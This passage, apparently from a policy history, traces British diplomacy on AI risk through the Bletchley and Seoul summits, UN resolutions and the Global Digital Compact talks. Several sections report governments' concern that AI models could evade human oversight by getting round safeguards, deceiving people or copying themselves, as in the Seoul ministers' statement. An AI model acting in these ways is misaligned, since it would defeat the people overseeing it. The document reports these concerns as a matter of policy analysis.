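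Officials wrote more warmly about the UN in the Chair's Summary, recording that participants welcomed the Advisory Body for its diverse membership and its work on options for governing AI. They also noted that a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had the widest international reach of any existing text. Participants had not signed the Summary and were not bound by it.

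### Which Security Council members signed

Eight of the fifteen Security Council members that met under Cleverly in July signed the Bletchley Declaration. The table also shows which of them joined the testing agreement on 2 November, as listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), and which signed the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

| Council member in July 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Testing agreement | Seoul ministers' statement |
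|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, United States, France, Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil, China | Yes | No | No |
| Albania, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Malta, Mozambique, Russia | No | No | No |

Malta is a partial exception, because the European Union, to which it belongs, joined all three.

Mozambique and Ecuador, which had raised the danger more directly in New York than any other country except China, did not sign the Bletchley declaration because they were not represented at the summit. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended from sub-Saharan Africa, but none of the three African countries on the Security Council that July did. The British documents do not explain how officials chose the guests, but a government's stated concern about losing control of AI had little to do with whether it was invited.

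China's signature on the general statement about risk was the main diplomatic achievement. China's ambassador had complained to the Council about "exclusive small clubs", and Dowden had told the Assembly that testing should develop in liberal democracies. The result satisfied both of them in a way, because China joined the statement but not the testing agreement, whose government members were the European Union and ten countries allied or friendly with the United States. The agreement therefore left open who would test a Chinese model, a question Dowden had also left open in September.

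Ministers told the UK Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. They did, largely because China and India were among them. At the UN, where each state counts once, the 28 countries made up about one in seven members.

### Guterres at Bletchley Park

Guterres arrived in London from Kathmandu late on the evening of 1 November, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in United Kingdom, 1-2 November*. He therefore missed the day governments agreed the Declaration, and spoke on 2 November.

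Guterres spoke about loss of control at Bletchley more clearly than he had before alongside British ministers. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, Guterres (2023) said that companies had released powerful models with little thought for safety, and that every such release raised the risk that criminals would use them, that "people could lose control" of the technology and that it could develop "in unintended directions". In July he had spoken to the Council only of "existential risks" without saying what they were. At Bletchley he distinguished misuse, loss of control and something like misalignment, which few other UN speakers had done, though he still did not describe a mechanism. He also said it was a widely accepted principle that people should be able to shut AI down.

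UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) left out the remark about losing control. In September, UN News had wrongly presented Dowden's warning as an example of misuse, so anyone who followed Britain's effort through its coverage would have learned little about what made that effort distinctive.

Guterres spent most of his speech on other subjects, including jobs, cultural diversity, surveillance and the concentration of advanced chip-making in one politically sensitive place. He spoke at length about inequality, saying that no African country ranked among the fifty best prepared for AI. He called for global oversight and, fairly pointedly for an invitation-only summit, described his Advisory Body as "truly universal", which he said meant that no country or group of countries could dominate.

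Guterres also said that the scientific report Britain had proposed could play "an important role" in informing the Advisory Body's work. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), Sunak told him that day that he looked forward to the Advisory Body's recommendations, which the summit's discussions and the report would inform.

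Sunak expected the UN to get its understanding of the risks from Bletchley, while Guterres expected the Advisory Body to sit at the centre of a global network and draw on Britain's report among other sources. These views were compatible as long as the UN did not want a scientific body of its own, but within a few months the Advisory Body recommended one.

### The argument over the guest list and the extreme risks

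Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, a British campaign for public influence over how people use data, wrote it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quoted the letter, which described the summit as "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The signatories, including Amnesty International and union federations from several continents, pointed to people whom software had fired or unfairly profiled when they applied for loans. They also objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to shape its rules.

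Ministers and officials had already defended the summit's guest list and subject that month. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said that the venue could take only about 100 people, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Sunak defended the subject in a speech on 26 October, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk "right now", but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported his remarks alongside the letter.

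Sunak's reason, which is close to Dowden's remark about insurance, is a decent one for holding a summit on an unlikely danger. But it does not explain why the people AI was already harming had so few places. Clifford's explanation is even less helpful, because the small size of the room explains why few guests were invited but not how they were chosen.

Some critics did take part in the summit, so the complaint that they were shut out was only partly right. The UK government's published list of confirmed guests included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, spoke on the second day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, she asked what would happen to systems already on the market that were known to affect jobs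 and privacy, and whose safety the summit was about. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point away from the summit, at the American embassy, asking whether it is not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm removes an old person from his healthcare plan.

Poorer countries were also better represented than some accounts suggest. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda sent government delegations. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, called this remarkable but judged representation of the global South outside governments "middling at best", with many European and American research institutions on the list. A writer for LSE Blogs complained that the agenda would leave out, among other things, the Kenyan workers who labelled AI training data for less than two dollars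 an hour.

Britain's strongest argument was for a division of labour, in which existing international processes and national policies would deal with the wider harms. The UK government's guide to the summit listed these processes as the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which consist mostly of rich or European countries. According to CSIS, nine of the countries at Bletchley, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership. Britain was therefore referring a Kenyan minister, whose main concern was the treatment of data workers, to bodies on which Kenya had no seat. The UN would have been the obvious alternative.

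China argued on behalf of the absent countries. Its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, asked for greater "representation and voice of developing countries" and for companies to share AI under open-source terms, as quoted in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. The second request conflicted with the summit's purpose. Openly released models are the cheapest way for a poorer country to get advanced AI, but the developer cannot withdraw them if someone later finds a dangerous ability, and CSIS reported that delegates were generally sceptical of them for this reason. Inviting more countries would not have resolved this conflict between the interests of countries that lacked AI and the precautions favoured by those that had it.

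Britain made some concessions. In the Chair's Summary, it recorded many participants' view that governments should tackle present harms as urgently as frontier risks, and that they could do both. It also announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa.

### The International Scientific Report

The report that Guterres had welcomed was first called "State of the Science" and later became the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The UK government limited it to reviewing existing research on the abilities and risks of frontier models and identifying where more was needed, without producing new research or making policy recommendations.

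Britain's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group. He already belonged to a UN scientific advisory board, which is separate from the Advisory Body on AI. States had a say through an expert panel that advised the writers. Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, told the House of Commons that the panel had members from 30 countries and representatives of the UN and the EU (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The secretariat was based in Britain's AI Safety Institute.

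Bhatti compared the report with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which take five to seven years each, and was proud that this one had taken six months. The design helps explain the speed. Governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to disown the result later. Bengio's panel only advised, which kept diplomats from bargaining over the science but left every government free to ignore it. The text was probably as independent as Bhatti claimed, but a sceptical delegate in New York could be expected to notice that one country had commissioned the report, chosen its chair and housed its staff.

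The interim edition came out in May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit. It described loss of control as a possible future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain general-purpose AI, even when it is clearly causing harm. It reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. Some experts thought that current efforts to build AI agents could lead to loss of control if they succeeded, but experts disagreed about how plausible such scenarios were, when they might happen and how hard they would be to prevent.

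This was close to what British officials had written in their discussion paper seven months earlier, but a much wider group of experts now backed it. Ministers who wanted to sound urgent could find little in it to help them. When Bhatti summarised the findings for MPs, he mentioned disinformation, fraud, disruption to jobs and the limits of the methods for assessing models, but not loss of control.

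The report was also the closest thing so far to an assessment of the "credible evidence" of existential risk that Mozambique had set as the condition for its proposed treaty. By the report's account, that condition had not been met, and the report's mandate did not allow it to recommend a treaty in any case. Mozambique had no member on the panel.

### The UN Advisory Body and the two resolutions

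The Advisory Body worked during the same months. Its members served as individuals and included Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council of the risk of human extinction, and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

According to the UN *Secretary-General's remarks to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Advisory Body had by May 2024 settled on an international scientific panel, regular dialogue on governing AI, common standards, money to help developing countries build capacity, and a small UN office to coordinate this work. The final report kept these proposals and added a framework for data. The Advisory Body decided against recommending an international AI agency for the time being, which probably pleased British officials. It added that states might need a stronger institution,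 able to monitor and enforce, if the risks became more serious. Mozambique had also linked stronger action to more serious risks, but with a treaty rather than an institution.

The scientific panel mattered most for Britain because Sunak had offered the UN a British-led report, while the UN's own advisers wanted a panel that every member state could regard as its own. UN member states later promised to create such a panel in the Global Digital Compact.

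On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, a United States initiative on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The resolution was non-binding and passed by consensus. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, including Britain and China, and Britain was one of a handful of countries that joined the American ambassador at a news conference afterwards to praise it.

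The resolution gives Britain's case only limited support, for two reasons. It applies only to non-military AI, though this keeps it out of the weapons debate. It also judges AI mostly by respect for human rights, and does not single out frontier models or mention people losing control of AI. It does encourage states to identify, test for and reduce risks before anyone deploys a system, which resembles what Clark had asked for in the Council. But British diplomats had backed a resolution on safe AI that left out the danger their ministers had raised in the Assembly six months before. They may have judged that a text every state could accept was more useful than one that raised a disputed scenario, and a consensus of 193 members would have been hard to get any other way.

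China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024, three days before the British general election. It was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, through training, shared infrastructure and technology transfer, rather than frontier risk. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a milder version of China's complaint to the Council about technological hegemony. Again no state asked for a vote, so Britain at least accepted it.

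The United States and China each led the General Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI within just over three months, the first on trustworthy systems and the second on access to them. Britain had chosen to focus on the AI safety summits instead.

### What changed at Seoul

Britain co-hosted the second summit with South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its two main texts differ greatly on control.

The leaders met by video on the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union, the same governments that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. In it, they treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and did not mention control, misalignment or catastrophe.

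The leaders at Seoul said much more about the UN than the 28 countries at Bletchley, China included, which six months earlier had referred only to "existing international fora". They wanted to strengthen cooperation through "the UN and its bodies", along with the G7, the G20, the OECD and others. They welcomed the March resolution by name, saying that it had "solidified the global understanding" of the need for safeguards. They also welcomed the talks on the Global Digital Compact and looked forward to the Advisory Body's final report. Praising the UN had become easier once it had texts to welcome, one of which was an American success, but the leaders still gave it no task.

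On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU went further than any group of governments had before in recognising that AI could escape human control. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. They also mentioned the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment", where the Bletchley signatories had referred only to "alignment with human intent".

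The ministers' statement paired capability with propensity, just as Britain's discussion paper paired ability with disposition. Readers could tell from the statement what was supposed to happen, and testers could look for it, which was not true of the phrase "issues of control".

For chemical and biological weapons, the ministers could cite existing law, including Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep such weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. They had no equivalent to cite for an AI system that escapes oversight. They agreed to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels at which a risk would become severe if nobody reduced it, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, accurately described this as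 the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, but they had not yet agreed on any.

Sixteen companies, including firms from China and the Middle East, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This amounted to a conditional pause, which Dowden had seemed to rule out when he spoke of an unstoppable race. The commitment was voluntary, and each company would set its own threshold.

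China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand did, although they had not been among the original Bletchley signatories. Bhatti told MPs that ministers from more than 28 nations had taken part, so some evidently attended without signing. The statement described how an AI system might escape human control. Ten months earlier, China's ambassador had asked in the Security Council for a "pause button" and warned of risks beyond human control.

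Guterres warned the leaders' session of a future in which the power of AI was controlled by a few people, "or worse", by algorithms beyond human understanding. He named disinformation, mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons as particular risks. He then asked the leaders to support the American and Chinese resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, which their diplomats were negotiating in New York.

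## January to September 2024: the Global Digital Compact negotiations

At the start of 2024, while British officials were preparing the Seoul summit, two ambassadors in New York began drafting the Global Digital Compact. Governments would have to agree on its text, which they had not had to do at the Security Council meeting or the general debate. This gave Britain a chance to seek every member state's consent to a sentence about people losing control of AI. Britain made at least four public statements on the Compact that year, but as far as the surviving records show, its diplomats never asked for such a sentence. They asked for a short text, respect for human rights and the use of existing UN bodies.

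### How the talks ran

Chola Milambo of Zambia replaced the Rwandan co-facilitator, joining Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden, who had held the role since 2023. They started with plenty of material. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides from the UN's trade and development body, reports fifteen meetings since February 2023, with over 5,000 participants, and more than 400 written contributions, including Britain's submission of April 2023.

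The co-facilitators heard from governments on 12 February 2024, circulated an outline of the Compact on 23 February and heard from governments again on 29 February. The outline's AI chapter was empty. Eneström explained that it was a placeholder while other UN discussions went on, and promised negotiators a real chapter. Those discussions were most likely the ones on the American resolution on AI, which the General Assembly adopted three weeks later.

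The co-facilitators finished a first full text, known as the zero draft, on 1 April. According to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them*, they presented it on 5 April and on 12 April began the first reading, in which delegations go through a draft and comment on it. The reading continued in early May. The co-facilitators then revised the text several times, and the General Assembly adopted it in September as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

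The February sessions are the best documented. Digital Watch, a policy site run by the Diplo Foundation, publishes software-generated reports based on the UN's recordings and warns that they may contain mistakes. The report on 12 February, for example, attributes Latvia's statement to the Compact itself. The full transcript available for 29 February is more reliable than a summary, but it is also machine-generated. After February, delegations sent written comments and negotiated the wording for five months. The UK could have asked for stronger language on AI safety in that period without the request appearing in the public statements.

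### What Britain said in February

Britain's fullest statement on AI in these talks came on 12 February. According to Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders (2024)* (2024), the British speaker wanted AI to be secure, ethical and reliable, and asked for an inclusive, evidence-based understanding of its risks, drawing on the AI Safety Summit, the OECD and "G-PAY", which must be a transcription error for GPAI, the Global Partnership on AI.

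This request is the closest Britain is known to have come to promoting the Bletchley agenda in the Compact talks. It covers one part of that agenda, the shared scientific assessment, but not state testing of models. The term "AI risks" is also broad enough that a delegate could have supported the request while thinking only of biased software or false information.

AI was a small part of the statement. The speaker also called for better connectivity and digital skills, and for attention to women, girls and people with disabilities. Britain favoured age checks that protect children online without breaching human rights. It preferred helping people recognise false information to simply restricting content. The speaker said that governments should agree on the Compact's content before designing any institutions to carry it out.

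Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) reproduces Britain's statement of 29 February word for word. The statement lasted a little over two minutes and did not mention AI. The British delegate said that the Compact had to be "clear, succinct, and direct" if people outside the UN were to take notice of it. The delegate wanted the preamble to set out the promise of digital technology and the importance of reducing its risks, and to reaffirm international human rights law. The delegate also said the Compact's principles should include responsible innovation, equality and the participation of people outside government.

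Delegates were commenting on an outline whose AI chapter was empty, which may partly explain this omission. But Uganda, China, Japan, Kenya, Bangladesh, El Salvador and others spoke about AI that day. Each country had three minutes, and the chair enforced the limit strictly. Nigeria's delegate ran out of time one sentence into the subject, but the British delegate finished with more than forty seconds left.

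Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) makes Britain sound firmer on institutions than it was. It lists Britain among sixteen countries and groups that wanted to build on existing bodies, avoid duplication or new institutions, or improve coordination. But the British delegate used the word "duplication" to refer to parallel negotiations. Governments were also working on the science and technology chapter of the Pact for the Future, and Britain did not want them to argue over the same questions in both texts.

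On institutions, the delegate suggested only that the Compact explain how existing UN processes could help carry it out. The delegate gave the example of the follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society, two UN meetings in 2003 and 2005 that settled many of the principles for governing the internet. This was much milder than the April 2023 request for no new structures.

### What other governments wanted from the AI chapter

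Uganda spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. The group asked why the AI chapter was empty and said that resolutions under discussion elsewhere should not pre-empt the Compact. It wanted "the vital leading role by the UN in AI governance" stated in the text, with equal participation for all countries. It also wanted richer countries to provide training and transfer technology, and the UN to track whether they did.

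China supported all this in its own statement and called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. It offered its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as a model, and opposed using technological advantages in AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit but still said that the UN must have the primary role.

The United States was the firmest opponent of new institutions. It said it did not support "mandating new institutions or duplicative processes", citing the Digital Cooperation Forum, the yearly meeting Guterres had proposed. It also said any transfer of technology had to be voluntary. The US did see a role for the UN in AI, and on 12 February it promoted the resolution it was then negotiating.

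The European Union said less about AI than one might expect given its own AI law. It wanted human rights throughout the Compact, and wanted companies, researchers and campaigners to take part in governing AI, as they do in governing the internet. It also wanted governments to carry out the Compact through existing institutions. Japan hoped the AI chapter would reflect the G7's Hiroshima Process.

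Russia objected to any new supranational body to regulate AI, as it had in the Security Council. According to the machine summary, its delegate argued that such a body might entrench the lead of countries already ahead in AI. Russia also wanted the Compact to be purely advisory and to leave out cyber security, which other UN groups were discussing. Britain had also asked in April 2023 for cyber security to be left out.

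Almost everyone opposed duplication, but they meant different things by it. The United States wanted no new UN bodies. The Group of 77 worried that a new follow-up process would repeat the work of existing ones, yet it wanted the UN to lead on AI. Russia was protecting negotiations in which it already had a strong position. British diplomats could agree with all of them, which may be why their own statement was so mild.

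### Whether any state raised loss of control

Digital Watch's summary of 29 February lists fourteen points that delegations made about emerging technologies, none of which concerns AI escaping human control. Digital Watch does not claim that the summary is complete, but the few statements closest to the subject are easy to identify.

Costa Rica, speaking also for the Dominican Republic, came closest. Its delegate wanted the Compact to go further than the American resolution and to separate "safe, well-tested, and widely shareable models" from unsafe ones that needed guardrails and oversight. The delegate added that no multilateral framework existed to decide "whether and how to develop advanced technologies", because the UN had never dealt with research inside companies and universities.

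Costa Rica's argument was close to Britain's. Separating safe models from unsafe ones requires testing, and Britain had just set up an institute to do it. But Costa Rica also asked who decides whether to build a technology, a question Dowden had set aside when he rejected a pause. Costa Rica had not been at Bletchley, and the British delegate had already spoken that day.

Speaking for the Baltic states about the responsible use of AI, Latvia asked for human oversight that "safeguards human control and decision-making", and added that AI was "not a force to fear". On 12 February, according to the machine summary, China said that people should always direct AI. These are principles for the governments and companies that use AI, and neither delegation described a system that would resist human direction.

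The states that had raised frontier AI risk in the Security Council in July 2023 did not press it in these talks. China's delegate spoke instead about training and equal rights. On 29 February Mozambique joined a statement by Portuguese-speaking countries on the need for local languages online. Governments discussed development, as the Compact's outline encouraged them to do. Britain was probably better placed than any of them to raise frontier AI risk.

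### The AI chapter from April to September

The co-facilitators wrote in the opening lines of the zero draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, that "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies harms all of us". "Missed use" means failing to use a technology that would have helped. In September 2023, Dowden had listed misuse, misadventure and misalignment. The UN's version kept misuse and replaced the other two with missed use, the complaint of countries that have too little technology.

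The co-facilitators also proposed an International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance, according to *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, complained in its comments on an early draft that the text called cooperation on AI governance urgent but was vague about how to achieve it. It also noted that few of the proposals would bring governments themselves together.

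In the next revision, the co-facilitators widened the panel's subject to all emerging technologies and turned the dialogue into an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. By 26 June they had returned to a panel on AI alone and a yearly dialogue, this time among member states. The drafts do not show who asked for which change.

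The June text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) and the version the Assembly adopted differ as follows on the points that matter most to the British argument.

| Subject | Draft of 26 June 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "New risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" | The same words |
| Human oversight | "Effective human oversight" of design, development, deployment and use; "robust human oversight of AI systems" | Both phrases stay, and the first now covers a longer list of stages, including testing and decommissioning |
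| Safety | Governments will support compatible "safety standards as well as risk management" | Governments will share best practices and promote common understanding; an appeal to standards bodies to uphold safety stays |
| UN Scientific Panel | Independent assessments of impact and risk, with annual reports | Assessments of impact, risk and opportunity, with no timetable |
| Global Dialogue | Annual, for member states, drawing on the panel's reports | No fixed frequency, open to others besides governments, and no stated link to the panel |
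| The UN's role | "Critical" in enabling and supporting AI governance | "Important" in shaping, enabling and supporting it |
| Money for AI in poorer countries | The secretary-general sets up a Global Fund | The secretary-general suggests options for voluntary finance |
| Military uses | Excluded when the text refers to existing work on safe AI | Excluded from the whole Compact |

The sentence on risk is the strongest in the Compact from a British point of view. Its phrase "risks for humanity", which every government accepted, is close to the July 2023 concept note's warning that AI could "endanger humanity". Risks "not yet fully known" could include loss of control, but also almost anything else, and the sentence covers all emerging technologies. It is therefore better evidence of general unease than of agreement with Dowden.

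In the Compact, governments treat human oversight mainly as a protection for human rights and sustainable development, and they want it "in compliance with international law". An official who checks a computer's decision on a welfare claim is exercising human oversight in this sense, while loss of control begins when such checks stop working.

Between June and September, negotiators lengthened the list of stages that need oversight. They adopted the definition of an AI system's life cycle from the American resolution of March, which runs from "pre-design" to decommissioning and includes evaluation and testing. This brought the Compact a little closer to what Britain's institute was doing, but governments said only that their approach to each stage would be responsible and subject to oversight, and did not commit to any testing.

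### What the negotiators took out

The loss of "safety standards as well as risk management" matters, though the phrase is short. Clark had complained to the Security Council about the lack of such standards. Under the June wording, all UN members would have agreed to support compatible safety standards, a commitment much harder to accept and meet than sharing best practices. Britain could have cited that commitment when it asked governments outside the summits to take testing seriously.

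The governments kept an appeal to technical standards organisations to develop AI standards that uphold "safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". The appeal has some value because companies follow such standards when customers demand them, but it asks others to act and gives safety the same weight as three other aims.

Negotiators also cut a link between the manipulation of information and security. In the June draft, governments would have recognised that such manipulation can "amplify risks for international peace and security". The adopted version of that passage mentions only human rights and development. Disinformation had been the most widely shared concern at Cleverly's meeting. In the Compact, governments confined themselves to "the non-military domain".

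Another passage fits poorly with the Bletchley agenda, because delegates at Bletchley had been sceptical of open AI models. In it, governments promised to develop and maintain such models by 2030 and encouraged partnerships to widen access to them. The Compact does call for open models to be "safe and secure", and between June and September negotiators added that digital public goods, the category that includes these models, should "do no harm". It does not specify who would check, or what should happen if a model proved harmful after release.

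The Compact mentions safeguards in the training of AI models only in its part on false information, where governments called on companies to build in protections against content such as hate speech and discrimination. They did not ask companies to guard against models acquiring unintended aims, which developers might also be able to prevent during training.

### The UN Scientific Panel and the British report

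Brazil had asked for something like the UN Scientific Panel before the co-facilitators included the panel in a draft. On 12 February, according to the machine summary, its delegate endorsed an international scientific body or forum that would build consensus on digital technologies, including AI, and make recommendations about their social and economic effects. On 29 February Brazil returned to the idea and described work that would identify risks, suggest ways to reduce them "on the basis of the best available science", and help countries adapt to changes in the job market. The UN Advisory Body was moving towards a panel at the same time.

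Britain had by then commissioned the International Scientific Report, so the panel proposed in the zero draft might have duplicated that report's work. Britain did not mention the panel in any of the four statements. The first two came before the zero draft, so they could not have been responses to the proposal. The later two, from July and September, were about human rights.

Both projects review evidence about the risks of AI, and neither was meant to make rules. Yoshua Bengio's team covered general-purpose AI and its dangers, while the panel was to assess the benefits and risks of every kind of AI. The larger difference is in ownership, since Britain commissioned Bengio's report and the panel was to sit "within the United Nations", with members from all parts of the world.

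A British official could therefore have argued against the panel because it might repeat Bengio's work more slowly and with more diplomatic interference. The same official could also have argued for it because it might carry Bengio's findings to the 160 or so governments that had not been at Bletchley and let his team concentrate on frontier AI.

A change in the wording favours the friendlier arrangement. In June the panel was to draw on "national and regional horizon-scanning initiatives" and research networks. In the adopted text it draws on "existing national, regional and international initiatives". The International Scientific Report already existed and was international, so the new wording gave the panel a reason to use it. Britain had an interest in this change, but so did every government in Bengio's expert group, and there is no evidence that British diplomats proposed it.

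The Compact left the panel's design for later. The president of the General Assembly was to appoint two more co-facilitators, and chose Costa Rica and Spain. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes their opening proposal of 19 March 2025, under which the secretary-general would appoint twenty experts to oversee the panel's reports and the General Assembly would elect another forty people to advise.

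Bengio's team also had advisers from governments, but UN member states would elect the panel's advisers. Election would make the panel harder for a sceptical government to dismiss as a British or Western project, but it would also give governments more ways to delay findings they dislike.

By including the panel and the dialogue in the Compact, member states created the kind of structures that Britain had asked them to avoid in 2023. They also requested a working group on data and a proposal for a new UN office on digital technology. But the AI bodies were limited enough for a government that disliked new institutions to accept. The panel has no power over companies or states, and the dialogue takes place "in the margins" of existing UN meetings. The AI chapter includes neither the supranational regulator that Russia had opposed nor the duplicate forum that the United States had opposed.

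### Human rights, and the adoption of the Compact

Britain made its two later statements in Geneva, where the UN's human rights bodies meet. The UK government's *UN Human Rights Council 56* (2024), published on 2 July, responded to a UN report on new technologies. Its speaker wanted the Compact to confirm that international law, including human rights law, applies online as it does offline, and to promote technology that helps people exercise their rights. The statement does not discuss frontier AI. Britain had also hosted a discussion in 2023 at Wilton Park, a British conference centre, where participants encouraged governments and companies to map the human rights risks of new technologies.

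Simon Manley, the ambassador to the UN in Geneva, gave the second Geneva statement after the change of government, but Britain's position on the Compact had hardly changed. Manley (2024), in *Presidential discussion on new technologies, AI and the digital divide*, called AI "a technology that develops exponentially" and said that governments were grappling with how to regulate it. He was proud that Britain had held the first AI Safety Summit and passed the role of host on to South Korea and France. He looked forward to a Compact with human rights at its centre.

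Manley made one request of the negotiators, that the Compact strengthen the UN human rights office's capacity to advise governments and others on digital technology. Guterres had proposed this, and in February Costa Rica had urged other delegations to support it. So British diplomats were willing to back a new UN service in the Compact when they cared about its subject.

They got about half of what they wanted. In the adopted text, governments acknowledge the office's efforts to provide such advice "within existing mandate and with voluntary resources", so the service continues but will expand only if governments choose to fund it.

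The General Assembly, including Britain, adopted the Compact without a vote. Three months later, Britain's representative told the Security Council that there had been significant progress in international cooperation, and mentioned the Compact and the AI summits together. The UK government published the statement as *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

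### Why Britain may have left frontier AI out

British officials did not explain in any of these statements why they said so little about frontier AI, so their reasons can only be inferred from the circumstances.

The most likely explanation is that Britain wanted to deal with frontier risk at the summits and everything else at the UN. The guide to the Bletchley summit had left AI's wider harms to other forums, and in the Compact talks Britain seems to have left frontier risk to the summits. Manley's speech fits this pattern, since he praised the summits for their work on AI safety and asked for the Compact to address human rights. A later remark in the Security Council also listed the summits and the Compact as separate achievements. But the division was not strict. On 12 February Britain cited its summit in the Compact talks as a basis for understanding AI's risks, and it could have done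 so again.

British diplomats may also have thought the subject too contentious for a text that needed consensus. China and Brazil had not signed the ministers' statement at Seoul, and both aligned themselves with the Group of 77. Developing countries might have demanded more technology transfer in exchange for such a sentence, or suspected that it was a pretext for withholding advanced models. The British concern would have been reasonable, but the same governments accepted "new risks for humanity", so there was room for at least a general statement about extreme risks.

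The timing of the general election may have made Britain cautious. Sunak called it in May, and British officials avoid new policy commitments during a campaign. The June draft, with its sentence on safety standards, came out eight days before polling day. The new ministers had about eleven weeks before the Compact's adoption, much of it in the summer holidays. This could explain a lack of British initiative from late May onwards, but not in February, when Sunak's government was still promoting Bletchley elsewhere.

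The setting also explains some of the pattern. Half of the statements were made in Geneva by diplomats at meetings about human rights, so they naturally focused on that subject. Their silence on loss of control is less significant than that of the delegate in New York on 29 February, who was discussing the structure of the whole Compact.

Britain could have proposed something quite small, one more clause asking the UN Scientific Panel to assess whether AI models might evade human oversight. The Compact already called for "robust human oversight of AI systems", and ministers at Seoul had recognised in May that a model might evade such oversight. The clause would have linked the two texts. States would have had to agree only that the danger was worth studying, not that it was real, and the clause would not have required a new body or treaty. China might have blocked it, but its ambassador had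 raised much the same danger a year earlier.

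## July 2024 onward: the Labour government's statements at the UN

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 and, in its stated plans, took frontier AI more seriously than Sunak's ministers had. In the King's Speech that month, which lists the laws a government intends to pass, it promised to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. It also kept the AI Safety Institute and the International Scientific Report, and continued to take part in the summits.

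The new government at first said much less about frontier AI risk at the UN. Its diplomats talked to the Security Council about disinformation, peacekeeping and development, and no minister raised the most advanced systems there until September 2025. The table compares Cleverly's and Dowden's speeches with four later British statements to the Council.

| Speaker | Frontier AI | Loss of control | AI Safety Institute (renamed in 2025) | International Scientific Report |
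|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleverly, July 2023 | No | No | Did not yet exist | Did not yet exist |
| Dowden, September 2023 (General Assembly) | Yes | Yes | Named its predecessor, the taskforce | Did not yet exist |
| Woodward, October 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| Kariuki, December 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| Lammy, September 2025 | Spoke of "superintelligence" instead | No | Yes | Yes |
| Miliband, September 2026 | Yes | No, but said the companies' warnings were right | Yes | No |

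### Two statements in the autumn of 2024

On 21 October 2024 the Council discussed how scientific advances affect peace and security. Woodward's statement, *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*, covered neurotechnology, engineering biology, exoskeletons, and quantum computers that might one day break encryption. Her only specific warning about AI was that states and armed groups were already using it to spread disinformation at scale.

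Woodward said Britain was working against disinformation, partly through the series of AI summits launched at Bletchley, and she mentioned no other purpose for the summits. The Bletchley signatories had listed disinformation among their concerns, but Sunak's officials had intended to leave the issue to other international processes.

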